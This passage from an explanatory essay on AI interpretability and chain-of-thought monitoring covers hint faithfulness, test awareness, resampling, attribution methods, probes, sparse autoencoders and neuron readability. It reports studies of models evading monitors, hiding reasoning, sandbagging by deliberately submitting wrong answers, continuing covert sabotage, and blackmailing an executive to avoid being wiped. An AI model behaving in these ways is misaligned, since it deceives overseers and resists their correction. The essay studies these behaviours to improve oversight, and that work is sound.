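That result depends on a lenient definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful in a "relaxed" sense because the text contains every major step from the clue to the answer. It fails Anthropic's stricter test because the model never acknowledges the clue. When the judge applied the strict test, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. They nearly always wrote out the steps, but often gave no source for them or a wrong one.

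The structure of the network explains why the steps appear. A model with several dozen layers can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. Attention carries information only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result that emerges near the top cannot return to the bottom for more work. If the model writes the result down, the new token enters at the first layer and the computation can continue. A long calculation therefore has to pass through the text, but favouring A because a professor favours A takes so few operations that the model can do it without writing anything down.

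Hint experiments with easy clues and METR's experiments with hard ones therefore measure different situations, so both sets of results can be right. The easy case is the relevant one for a loan application, because a model can associate a postcode with an ethnic group, and lean towards "refuse", in one forward pass. METR lists the use of protected characteristics in reviewing CVs among the behaviours that a chain of thought may not reveal, along with flattery and subtle differences in behaviour under test. It expects complex plans, such as sabotage that takes many steps, to be much easier to detect.

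Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in parallel. *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) reports that they found chain of thought to be more faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. Emmons's team prompted models to reason in a marked-off part of their ordinary output, whereas METR studied the separate traces that reasoning models produce. The agreement is more convincing because the groups used different models and different kinds of text.

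METR also tested whether o3, without being shown the clue, could tell that the model had used one. It gave o3 the mathematics problem, the model's reasoning and its answer, but not the original prompt. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It caught about 99% even when the clue was trivial, because a model that has not solved a hard problem rarely writes a convincing solution to it.

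Those rates would be less useful for detecting rare misbehaviour. If one run in a thousand involved it, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case it caught. METR acknowledges that the rates may not be good enough for every use, and that its tests were artificial. Without instruction, the models tended to ignore the clues, in many cases more than 85% of the time, so METR firmly told them to use whatever they were given. That instruction may have made them more open about using the clues. The runs with and without clues also came from different prompts, which could have made them easier to tell apart than good and bad conduct on the same task.

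### Written reasoning as a cause

A detector can work even if the written reasoning has no effect on what the model does, just as smoke reveals a fire without causing it. To test whether the reasoning does have an effect, researchers have to edit it and let the model continue from the edited version.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied "scheming", the covert pursuit of undesirable goals, in OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Both models often wrote in their chains of thought that they suspected a test, and safety training made them write this more often, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. That made the results of the training hard to interpret, because a model that takes fewer covert actions afterwards may have learned to follow the rules, or it may behave well because it recognises more of the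 tests.

Covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed statements of test awareness from the chain of thought, and less frequent when they added them. Changing the statements changed the rate, so by Woodward's definition they were a cause of the behaviour and not just a commentary on a decision the network had already made.

The experiment gives less evidence about cases where a model recognises a test without writing that down. Deleting a sentence leaves the test scenario in the prompt, and the model's activations may still represent it as a test. The full effect of test awareness could therefore be larger than the edits suggest. The experiment also does not show how much of the improvement after safety training came from recognising tests. It does show the direction of the effect, so a good test result is less reassuring.

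A sentence can also influence a model even if it is false. A model in ordinary use might behave better after writing "this is probably a test", even though nobody is testing it. And a model can write one thing and do another. In one example from the same research, a model listed all ten correct answers to a test question in its chain of thought, then submitted only five and deliberately changed two of them to wrong ones. An overseer who assumed the output followed from the reasoning would have expected ten correct answers.

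### Whether models can observe their own states

Everything so far concerns text that a model writes while working. Researchers have separately studied whether a model can report on its activations when asked. This is hard to test because the model was trained on many human descriptions of inner life and can imitate them, so researchers need a case in which they know what the right report would be.

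Jack Lindsey of Anthropic created such cases in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025). He first found a pattern of activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, by comparing the model's activations on inputs with and without it. In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers could insert thoughts into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. He added the pattern to the activations at a chosen layer in some trials and added nothing in others. The text of the conversation didn't reveal whether he had added a pattern or what the concept might be.

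Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and correctly named the inserted concept in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. It almost never reported an insertion when there was none. Lucky guesses cannot explain this, because the model would have had to pick the right concept out of thousands. In some successful trials it reported the insertion before writing anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own words.

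These rates make a "yes" far more informative than a "no". Suppose researchers insert a concept in half of the trials. If the model says it notices something, it is very probably right. If it says it notices nothing, the probability that a concept was inserted falls only from 50% to about 44%, because the model misses four insertions in five. An auditor who asks a model whether something unusual is influencing it can therefore learn a little if the model says yes, but almost nothing if it says no.

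Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how such reports can go wrong. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called it an accident. But when he also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word, the model more often said it had meant to write the word and gave a reason. This suggests that the model's answer depended on its earlier activations and not just on whether the word suited the conversation, although the intention it claimed was one Lindsey had planted.

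Noticing a planted concept is very different from explaining a decision. The lender's engineer needs to know whether the postcode changed the answer, rather than whether the model is "thinking about" postcodes. These experiments don't show that a model can report whether it did without help.

Some researchers train models to explain themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues ran interpretability experiments on models and used the results as training examples. The models learned to describe what a feature represents, how changing their activations would alter the output, and which parts of an input influenced an answer. A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This is some evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can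 use information about itself that an outsider lacks.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett and colleagues, 2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as flats or loans using randomly generated weights for their attributes, for example a strong preference for a low interest rate. The models could then report roughly how much weight they gave to each attribute, though their training examples contained only choices. Further training in reporting the weights made their reports more accurate, including for choices that this training had not covered.

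A trained self-report is a prediction of what an experiment would find. The engineer could use these reports to predict the result of the postcode swap for thousands of applicants, then run the swap on a sample. She would still need the sample, because the model might have learned what explanations usually look like, and its accuracy may not carry over to unusual cases.

### Monitorability in 2026

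Companies already use automated monitors to read models' chain of thought for signs of misconduct. This does not require a complete explanation of each output, only text that reveals enough of the serious problems. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-signed a paper in mid-2025 that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

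In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI calls the decline "substantial" in the model's system card, the longer document on its testing, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

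OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits METR's findings. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, but if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the difference could arise because Astra's reasoning reveals less, rather than because it behaves better. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

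A model's architecture may also affect how much of its reasoning it writes out. Forkast reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which a model repeats part of its internal computation before writing the next token. OpenAI's safety overview does not mention this. If the report is right, Astra can do more sequential work before each token, and some tasks that used to require written steps no longer do. METR warned in 2025 that a change of architecture could make chain of thought less useful in this way.

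Training can also make the reasoning less informative. A model that loses reward for writing about misconduct may learn to stop writing about it while continuing the misconduct. Developers who want to monitor the chain of thought therefore try not to reward or penalise what it contains. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for accidentally doing so more than once. Redwood, a non-profit that works on controlling untrusted models, worries that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look like an honest error, and that later models could learn to reason misleadingly too if they learn from earlier models' reasoning. It also notes that Anthropic's assessment of the risks from its models does not rely much on being able to monitor their reasoning.

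A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supports that caution. The institute had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, take over tasks in which a model had already begun to undermine research in small ways. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. When it continued, its outputs were much more likely than Opus 4.6's to be inconsistent with its chain of thought, according to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*.

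Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that it is the same underlying model as the more widely available Fable 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic found stronger covert capabilities than in earlier models, but not enough to overturn its argument that the risk is low. He agrees for now, but fears that describing each model only by how it differs from the last makes it easy to excuse a long series of small changes.

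The more immediate difficulty is that Mythos 5.2 often suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both versions expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic acknowledges this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model's written output may also understate its suspicion. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words, had already revealed signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests, though its reasoning almost never mentioned this.

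Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behavioural audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. OpenAI and Apollo Research could determine the direction of the effect for o3 and o4-mini by removing sentences from the models' reasoning. When a model recognises a test without writing it down, researchers have no sentence to remove and would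 have to change its activations instead.

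## Changing the input and watching the output

The postcode swap tested one fact in one application. An application contains dozens of facts, and some matter only in combination, so many attribution methods divide the credit for an output among all the parts of the input.

### Dividing the credit

The best-known method comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how players in a cooperative game could share their winnings. In another invented example, a model scores loan applications from 0 to 1, and an applicant has a high income and low debt. The model gives these scores to the four possible combinations:

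| | High debt | Low debt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low income | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| High income | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Together the two facts raise her score by 0.6. Income's share of that depends on which fact the calculation adds first, because a high income is worth more to someone with low debt. Shapley's solution is to average over the orders:

| | Credit to high income | Credit to low debt |
| --- | --- | --- |
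| Income added first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Debt added first | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The averages sum to 0.6, so the method accounts for the whole rise. With 20 facts there are more than a million combinations, so SHAP, a popular tool that applies Shapley's idea to machine learning, has to estimate the values from a sample. It also needs a definition of "without" a fact, because a model that takes income as an input cannot run if the income is missing. SHAP typically substitutes values from the training data and averages the results. The credit each fact receives therefore depends on which population the applicant is compared with.

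The four scores do not show how the model computed them. One model might add 0.3 for high income, 0.1 for low debt and another 0.2 for having both, while another might look up the score in a stored table. Models that give the same four scores can also give different scores to other applicants. Suppose "low" and "high" income meant €20,000 and €60,000, and one model raises the score steadily between those incomes while another raises it all at once at €50,000. An applicant with low debt who earns €40,000 then gets 0.55 from the first model and 0.3 from the second. A model could even match all four scores but give lower scores for incomes just above €60,000, so that a small pay rise would lower the score of the applicant whose income received a credit of 0.4.

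### Heatmaps

A saliency map estimates how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's output. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used these maps to examine a classifier that was good at recognising horses. The maps often highlighted a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset. The researchers confirmed that the classifier was relying on the tag by pasting it onto a picture of a car, which the classifier then labelled a horse.

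Maps can also look convincing without depending much on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This erases what the network has learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change a good deal. Some methods' maps barely changed. They still traced the outlines of objects in the picture, which is presumably why people had found them persuasive. This check can only rule methods out, because a map that changes with the weights may still highlight the wrong pixels.

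### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline, such as scores of 0.4 and 0.2 for a difference of 0.6. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's contribution. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, another common method for neural networks.

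Suppose the applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score. According to the theorem, no rule that uses only a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to answer such questions better than random guessing. The theorem requires that the input can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. The model must also come from a family flexible enough to combine the behaviour being asked about near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet this condition, but linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly, do not.

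The proof relies on the baseline, which makes the attribution depend partly on the model's outputs for people unlike the applicant. Changing the model's function only for people very different from her can therefore give her income any attribution, while leaving the model's behaviour near her unchanged. A pay rise could improve her result under one model and worsen it under another, yet both models could give her income the same attribution of 0.4.

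This describes the worst case, and ordinary training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no better than chance on images.

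They propose instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. They calculate that, if a model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether it responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The theorem does not affect the postcode swap, which measures the model's response directly. A lender that follows the Court of Justice's suggestion should therefore rerun the application with changed details instead of quoting a Shapley value.

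Correlated inputs cause a further problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If income and house prices rise together, two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying on income and the other on house prices. A ranking faithful to each model would then change when the lender retrained, even if the lending decisions hardly changed.

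### Resampling

Researchers can edit a language model's prompt or its written reasoning. OpenAI and Apollo Research, for example, edited the parts of a model's reasoning where it mentioned being tested. Deleting a sentence and running the model once proves little, because the answer might have changed by chance.

Resampling deals with this by running the model many times. A researcher cuts the transcript just before the sentence in question and lets the model continue from there, perhaps 100 times. She then repeats this with the sentence left in place, or with an edited version of it, and compares how often each outcome occurs. For example, if the lender's model refuses an applicant in 80 of 100 continuations that include the sentence "this district has many defaults", and in 35 of 100 that start without it, the sentence raised the probability of refusal by about 45 percentage points, with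 a margin of error of about 12 points. The method needs no access to activations, but the researcher must be able to restart the model in the middle of its reasoning.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect transcript for each. The transcripts averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers ran 100 continuations for each sentence. The model often replaced a deleted sentence with a paraphrase, which reveals nothing about whether the idea mattered, so they kept only the runs in which the replacement had a different meaning. They then measured a sentence's importance as

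Σₐ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

where p(a) is the probability of answer a after such a replacement and q(a) its probability with the original sentence. The result is zero if the sentence makes no difference to the answers, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities diverge.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that recalled facts or did calculations. In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was initially heading toward 20, which counts a leading zero. Its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, kept falling until sentence 13, where it decided to convert the number to decimal. That decision sharply raised the chance. An older technique, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, did not show the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the conversion.

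The pattern also appeared in a second, 8-billion-parameter model, although Bogdan and colleagues reused the same ten problems. When nearly all the replacements are paraphrases, few runs remain for the comparison, so the estimate becomes unreliable.

### Which sentences make a difference

Most sentences in a model's reasoning seem to make very little difference to its answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that only a small subset of steps in mathematical reasoning causally influences the answer, and that these are often mixed with "decorative" steps. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured this on a larger scale in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They collected 1,800 answers to 180 mathematics problems from each of three small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, and ran 50 continuations from every step. They called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of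 reaching the model's final answer by more than ten percentage points. For the smallest model, with its long-reasoning mode off, about 2% of steps were consequential.

Readers cannot easily pick out those steps. In one transcript, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake, using similar words each time. The first check did not change the probability of its final answer, but the second found a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify the consequential steps from the text. On a standard measure of how well a ranking picks out rare items, the best model scored about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the data allowed. Models trained for this task reached about half of that maximum on wrong answers but only 10–20% on correct ones.

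A low score can also mislead, because the step may still be logically necessary. If a model will work out 17 × 24 correctly in every continuation, cutting out the sentence that gives the product only makes the model write it again, so the sentence scores zero. Du and colleagues accept this, since they set out to measure how far a step moves the model from its expected course. The choice of definition may be one reason the studies disagree about calculations. Calculations ranked low in *Thought Anchors* but were among the steps most often consequential when a Qwen3 model reasoned at length to a correct answer. Both studies found that expressions of doubt and changes of course matter.

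Resampling also takes a lot of computation. At 100 continuations per sentence, a 144-sentence transcript needs more than 14,000. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that generates no new text. It deletes one sentence at a time from a fixed transcript and calculates the probability the model assigns to each later sentence, which takes one forward pass per deletion. That makes it practical for explaining the particular transcript a user is reading. Unlike resampling, though, it cannot show whether the model would have reached the same answer by another route.

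### Stated motives and hidden influences

In 2025 Anthropic published a test in which a model managing a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model. Some models threaten to expose him, and their reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such sentences state the motive for the blackmail. They used four large reasoning models, with 20 blackmail transcripts from each and 100 continuations per sentence.

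A deleted idea may reappear a few sentences later, so the researchers kept resampling until it no longer did, and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences planning the blackmail had a larger effect. This is good evidence against taking the stated motive at face value. But as in the test-awareness experiment, the prompt stayed the same, so the threat of being wiped may still have influenced the model.

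They also found that inserting sentences that discouraged blackmail, whether handwritten or copied from other transcripts, had very little effect on how often it occurred. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail altogether. A model often ignores or overrides a sentence that does not fit its reasoning, so an experiment with handwritten edits can make written reasoning look less influential than it is.

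Resampling can also trace influences that do not appear in a model's chain of thought. Macar and colleagues used 40 questions on which a DeepSeek model chose a wrong answer more often when given a hint that a professor favoured it. For each question, they found a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted its opening sentences after the same question with the hint removed, and let the model finish. The more of the hinted reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint's effect was spread across many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider, rather than contained in a single sentence. Hinted transcripts contained the word "Wait" 30% less often than unhinted ones.

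Du and colleagues saw something different when they left the hint in place. They gave the smallest Qwen3 model 100 accounts of people behaving badly, with a hint that the account's author was not in the wrong. The model's answers matched the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of them contained a consequential step, compared with 58% without the hint. In the example they describe, the answer was nearly settled before the reasoning began. The two sets of results are compatible because a hint can settle an answer directly while also slanting the reasoning enough to lead a model without the hint to the same answer. An auditor who tests only the sentences in the reasoning would miss the hint's direct influence.

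In the case closest to the loan applicant's, Macar and colleagues had another Qwen3 model decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, changing only the names on the résumés to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Models almost never mention gender or ethnicity in such decisions. The researchers grouped similar sentences from thousands of transcripts and found that some kinds affected the decision. For instance, calling a candidate overqualified made rejection more likely. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for white men tended to favour an interview, though the correlation was modest (r = 0.25). In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for about 78% of the name's effect on average. This is weaker evidence of cause than resampling would give.

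Only the name in the prompt changed, so the name caused the difference in interview rates. Resampling identified kinds of sentence that affected the decision. Neither experiment shows how a name makes the model more likely to write one sentence than another. As with the postcode, an inference about ethnicity and a bare association could produce the same results, and distinguishing them requires examining the activations.

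## Reading a model's internal state

If the lender's model infers an applicant's ethnicity from her name or postcode, that inference should appear somewhere in its activations, which are several thousand unlabelled numbers for each token at each layer. Researchers have several ways of turning these numbers into something a person can read, none of which changes the computation.

### Linear probes

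A linear probe is a small classifier that detects one chosen concept in the activations. The lender's engineer could collect applications from people whose ethnicity she knows, run them through the model, and record the activation vector h at one layer for each. She then fits a vector of weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

comes out close to 1 for applicants from one group and close to 0 for everyone else. The term w · h measures how far the activation points in the direction w. A cruder recipe skips the fitting. She averages the activations for the group, subtracts the average for everyone else, and uses the difference as her direction.

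She has to test the probe on applications she did not use to fit it. If each activation contains 4,000 numbers and she has only 1,000 applications, some w will almost always separate them perfectly, even if she assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

The blog Astral Codex Ten calls the linear probe "the dumbest possible technique" but also a workhorse of the field. Anthropic used one to look for signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognised tests, and found them 8% to 17% of the time. A probe takes so little compute that it can run on every output, and it can detect things the model never writes.

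A probe's accuracy is limited by the examples used to train it. If every applicant from one group in the engineer's sample also lived in the same district, her probe may detect the district rather than the group. A model may also represent a concept in several directions, such as cats as pets and cats in biology, and a probe fitted to one can miss the others. Training a model against a probe makes this problem worse. If a developer penalises activations that point in the "ethnicity" direction while still rewarding the model for predicting past decisions, training may move the information to another direction, where the probe no longer detects it.

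A probe also detects only what someone chose to look for. An engineer who does not suspect that her model infers applicants' ethnicity will not build a probe for it. Researchers have therefore long wanted an inventory of everything a network represents.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

The neuron is the obvious place to start such an inventory. Each neuron in a feed-forward step computes an activation from the incoming vector, multiplies a fixed output vector by that activation, and adds the result to the vector that the layers pass along. If each neuron stood for one concept, researchers could label the neurons one by one.

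Many neurons seemed to represent several concepts. In the standard example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The leading explanation for such polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a direction across many neurons, with the directions overlapping.

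Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains how two neurons can carry five concepts. The two activations are coordinates on a flat surface, and the concepts are five directions 72 degrees apart. If concept A is present with strength 1, a reading along A's own direction gives 1, and a reading along either neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only A's reading above zero. Each neuron is hard to interpret on its own, because a neuron aligned with A also responds to both of A's neighbours.

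The scheme fails when concepts occur together. If A's two neighbours are both present and A is not, their vectors add up to a vector of length 0.62 in A's direction. After the subtraction, the reading for A is 0.31 and the readings for the two concepts that are present are zero. Superposition is therefore useful only if most concepts are absent most of the time.

Concepts interfere less in larger networks because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In 4,000 dimensions, two random directions have a typical overlap of 1/√4000, or about 0.016. If 30 other concepts are active, their combined interference with any one reading is around √30 × 0.016, or 0.09, which is small enough to ignore. With 3,000 active, it would be about 0.87, nearly as large as the signal.

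### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, the units worth labelling are directions that nobody knows in advance. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, looked for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations. It has a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, …, usually many more than there are neurons, and approximates an activation x as

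x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

where b is a constant vector and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. The autoencoder computes each strength from the activation itself, fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ), so a strength is never negative and can be exactly zero. In the basic version, training adjusts all these quantities to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

averaged over a very large number of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero, so that the autoencoder describes each activation with a handful of features out of thousands. The directions have a fixed length, because otherwise the training could avoid the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

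The constant λ sets how much brevity matters relative to accuracy. Suppose one description of an activation has a squared error of 0.02 and strengths that add up to 4, and a longer description has an error of 0.01 and strengths that add up to 9. With λ = 0.01, the losses are 0.06 and 0.10, so the shorter description is better. With λ = 0.001, they are 0.024 and 0.019, so the longer one is better. The features a researcher gets depend on the λ and dictionary size she chooses.

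Because the autoencoder does not produce labels for its features, a person or a language model reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and guesses what they have in common. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer and found many features they could interpret, including one that seemed to represent God. Researchers then trained autoencoders on much larger models, including commercial ones.

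### Results against sparse autoencoders

A feature may respond to more than its label describes. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature labeled "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to apparently unrelated text, and different teams that decomposed the same model reported different results. Some of the apparent order may not come from the model's training, since autoencoders also find readable features in networks with random weights.

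Another weakness was that autoencoders reconstructed activations imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that when researchers replace a model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's version, its predictions usually become about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought the usual way of reporting results hid this. Prediction loss gets harder to reduce as it falls, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than an equal rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, agreed in reply but said it is hard to convert losses into computing power accurately. The part that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct could include whatever made the lender's model refuse.

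The most damaging results came from practical tests. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than classifiers built on SAE features, and it then gave SAEs a lower priority. The same year, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues made a broader comparison under conditions that ought to favour clean features, such as few training examples, mislabelled data, or test data unlike the training data. SAE features won on some datasets, but adding them to the standard methods brought no consistent improvement. On AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, SAEs did worse than even simple baselines, as *Methodological disaster zone* notes in its annotations to a satirical verse about the field.

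Defenders of SAEs answer that these comparisons test concepts the researcher already has in mind, where a probe trained on labelled examples should win. An SAE needs no labels and might find a concept nobody had thought of. In his 2024 reply to Bushnaq, Nanda guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their poor reconstructions. This defence is reasonable, but it needs evidence that SAEs make discoveries that simpler methods miss, and that evidence is mixed. In one series of tests, AI agents investigated a model that Anthropic had given a hidden aim. They succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one trained on a corpus that lacked the documents describing the aim. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search the training data for documents that revealed the aim.

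### Are neurons readable after all?

SAEs are needed only if neurons are unreadable, and in 2026 several researchers re-examined whether they are. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that neurons in the feed-forward steps are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. They used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons, without an SAE.

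Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who had helped propose superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, went much further in October. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. When he looked again at the pictures that activate the cat-and-car neuron, he saw that they all contain a V shape, such as the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames but not to a snail's shell.

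He attributes most other cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and develops others from it. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr" and also on long strings of apparently random characters in web addresses, which turned out to encode words containing "pr". He blames the remaining confusion on weak tools and on flaws in the design of early networks. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but he finds that 99–100% of them are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

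Cammarata's figures for language models are preliminary. A neuron in such a model can have a positive or a negative activation, and his figures for Qwen3-32B count these two sides, or "poles", rather than whole neurons. He estimates that roughly nine in ten poles do a single main job, apart from minor offshoots, and that about 7% do two related jobs. He cannot yet explain the other 2–4%. The share of whole neurons with a single main job must be lower. If the two poles were independent, both would have one main job in only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and those two jobs might be unrelated.

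Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a more direct comparison. In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample that size is only about four percentage points, so the doubts are about how he decides that a neuron has one meaning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work important but warns against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because they measure different things.

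IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Someone who tries hard enough can find a common thread in almost any collection of things. The V-shape explanation is better because it predicts which new pictures will activate the neuron, and those predictions could have failed. "Do it yourself" is a weaker case because knowing that a neuron detects "iy" would not lead anyone to predict that it responds to that phrase.

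Nanda also doubts that readable neurons would give a complete understanding of a model. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Every neuron in the lender's model might have a sensible label, such as "surname ending" or "northern town", and the inference about ethnicity could still exist only in a combination of neurons.

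Some of the disagreement comes from asking what activates a neuron instead of what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined the vector that each neuron adds. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, one neuron pushes the model toward the word "John" in prompts about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron are an odd mixture, but its contribution is the same in both prompts. An automated description of when it activates did not mention John.

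Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also tested the idea that facts are spread over so many neurons that nobody could read them. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. These results support Cammarata's optimism about individual neurons, but they do not entirely contradict superposition, because a neuron that adds one concept at a time could add different concepts on different occasions.

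### Putting activations into words

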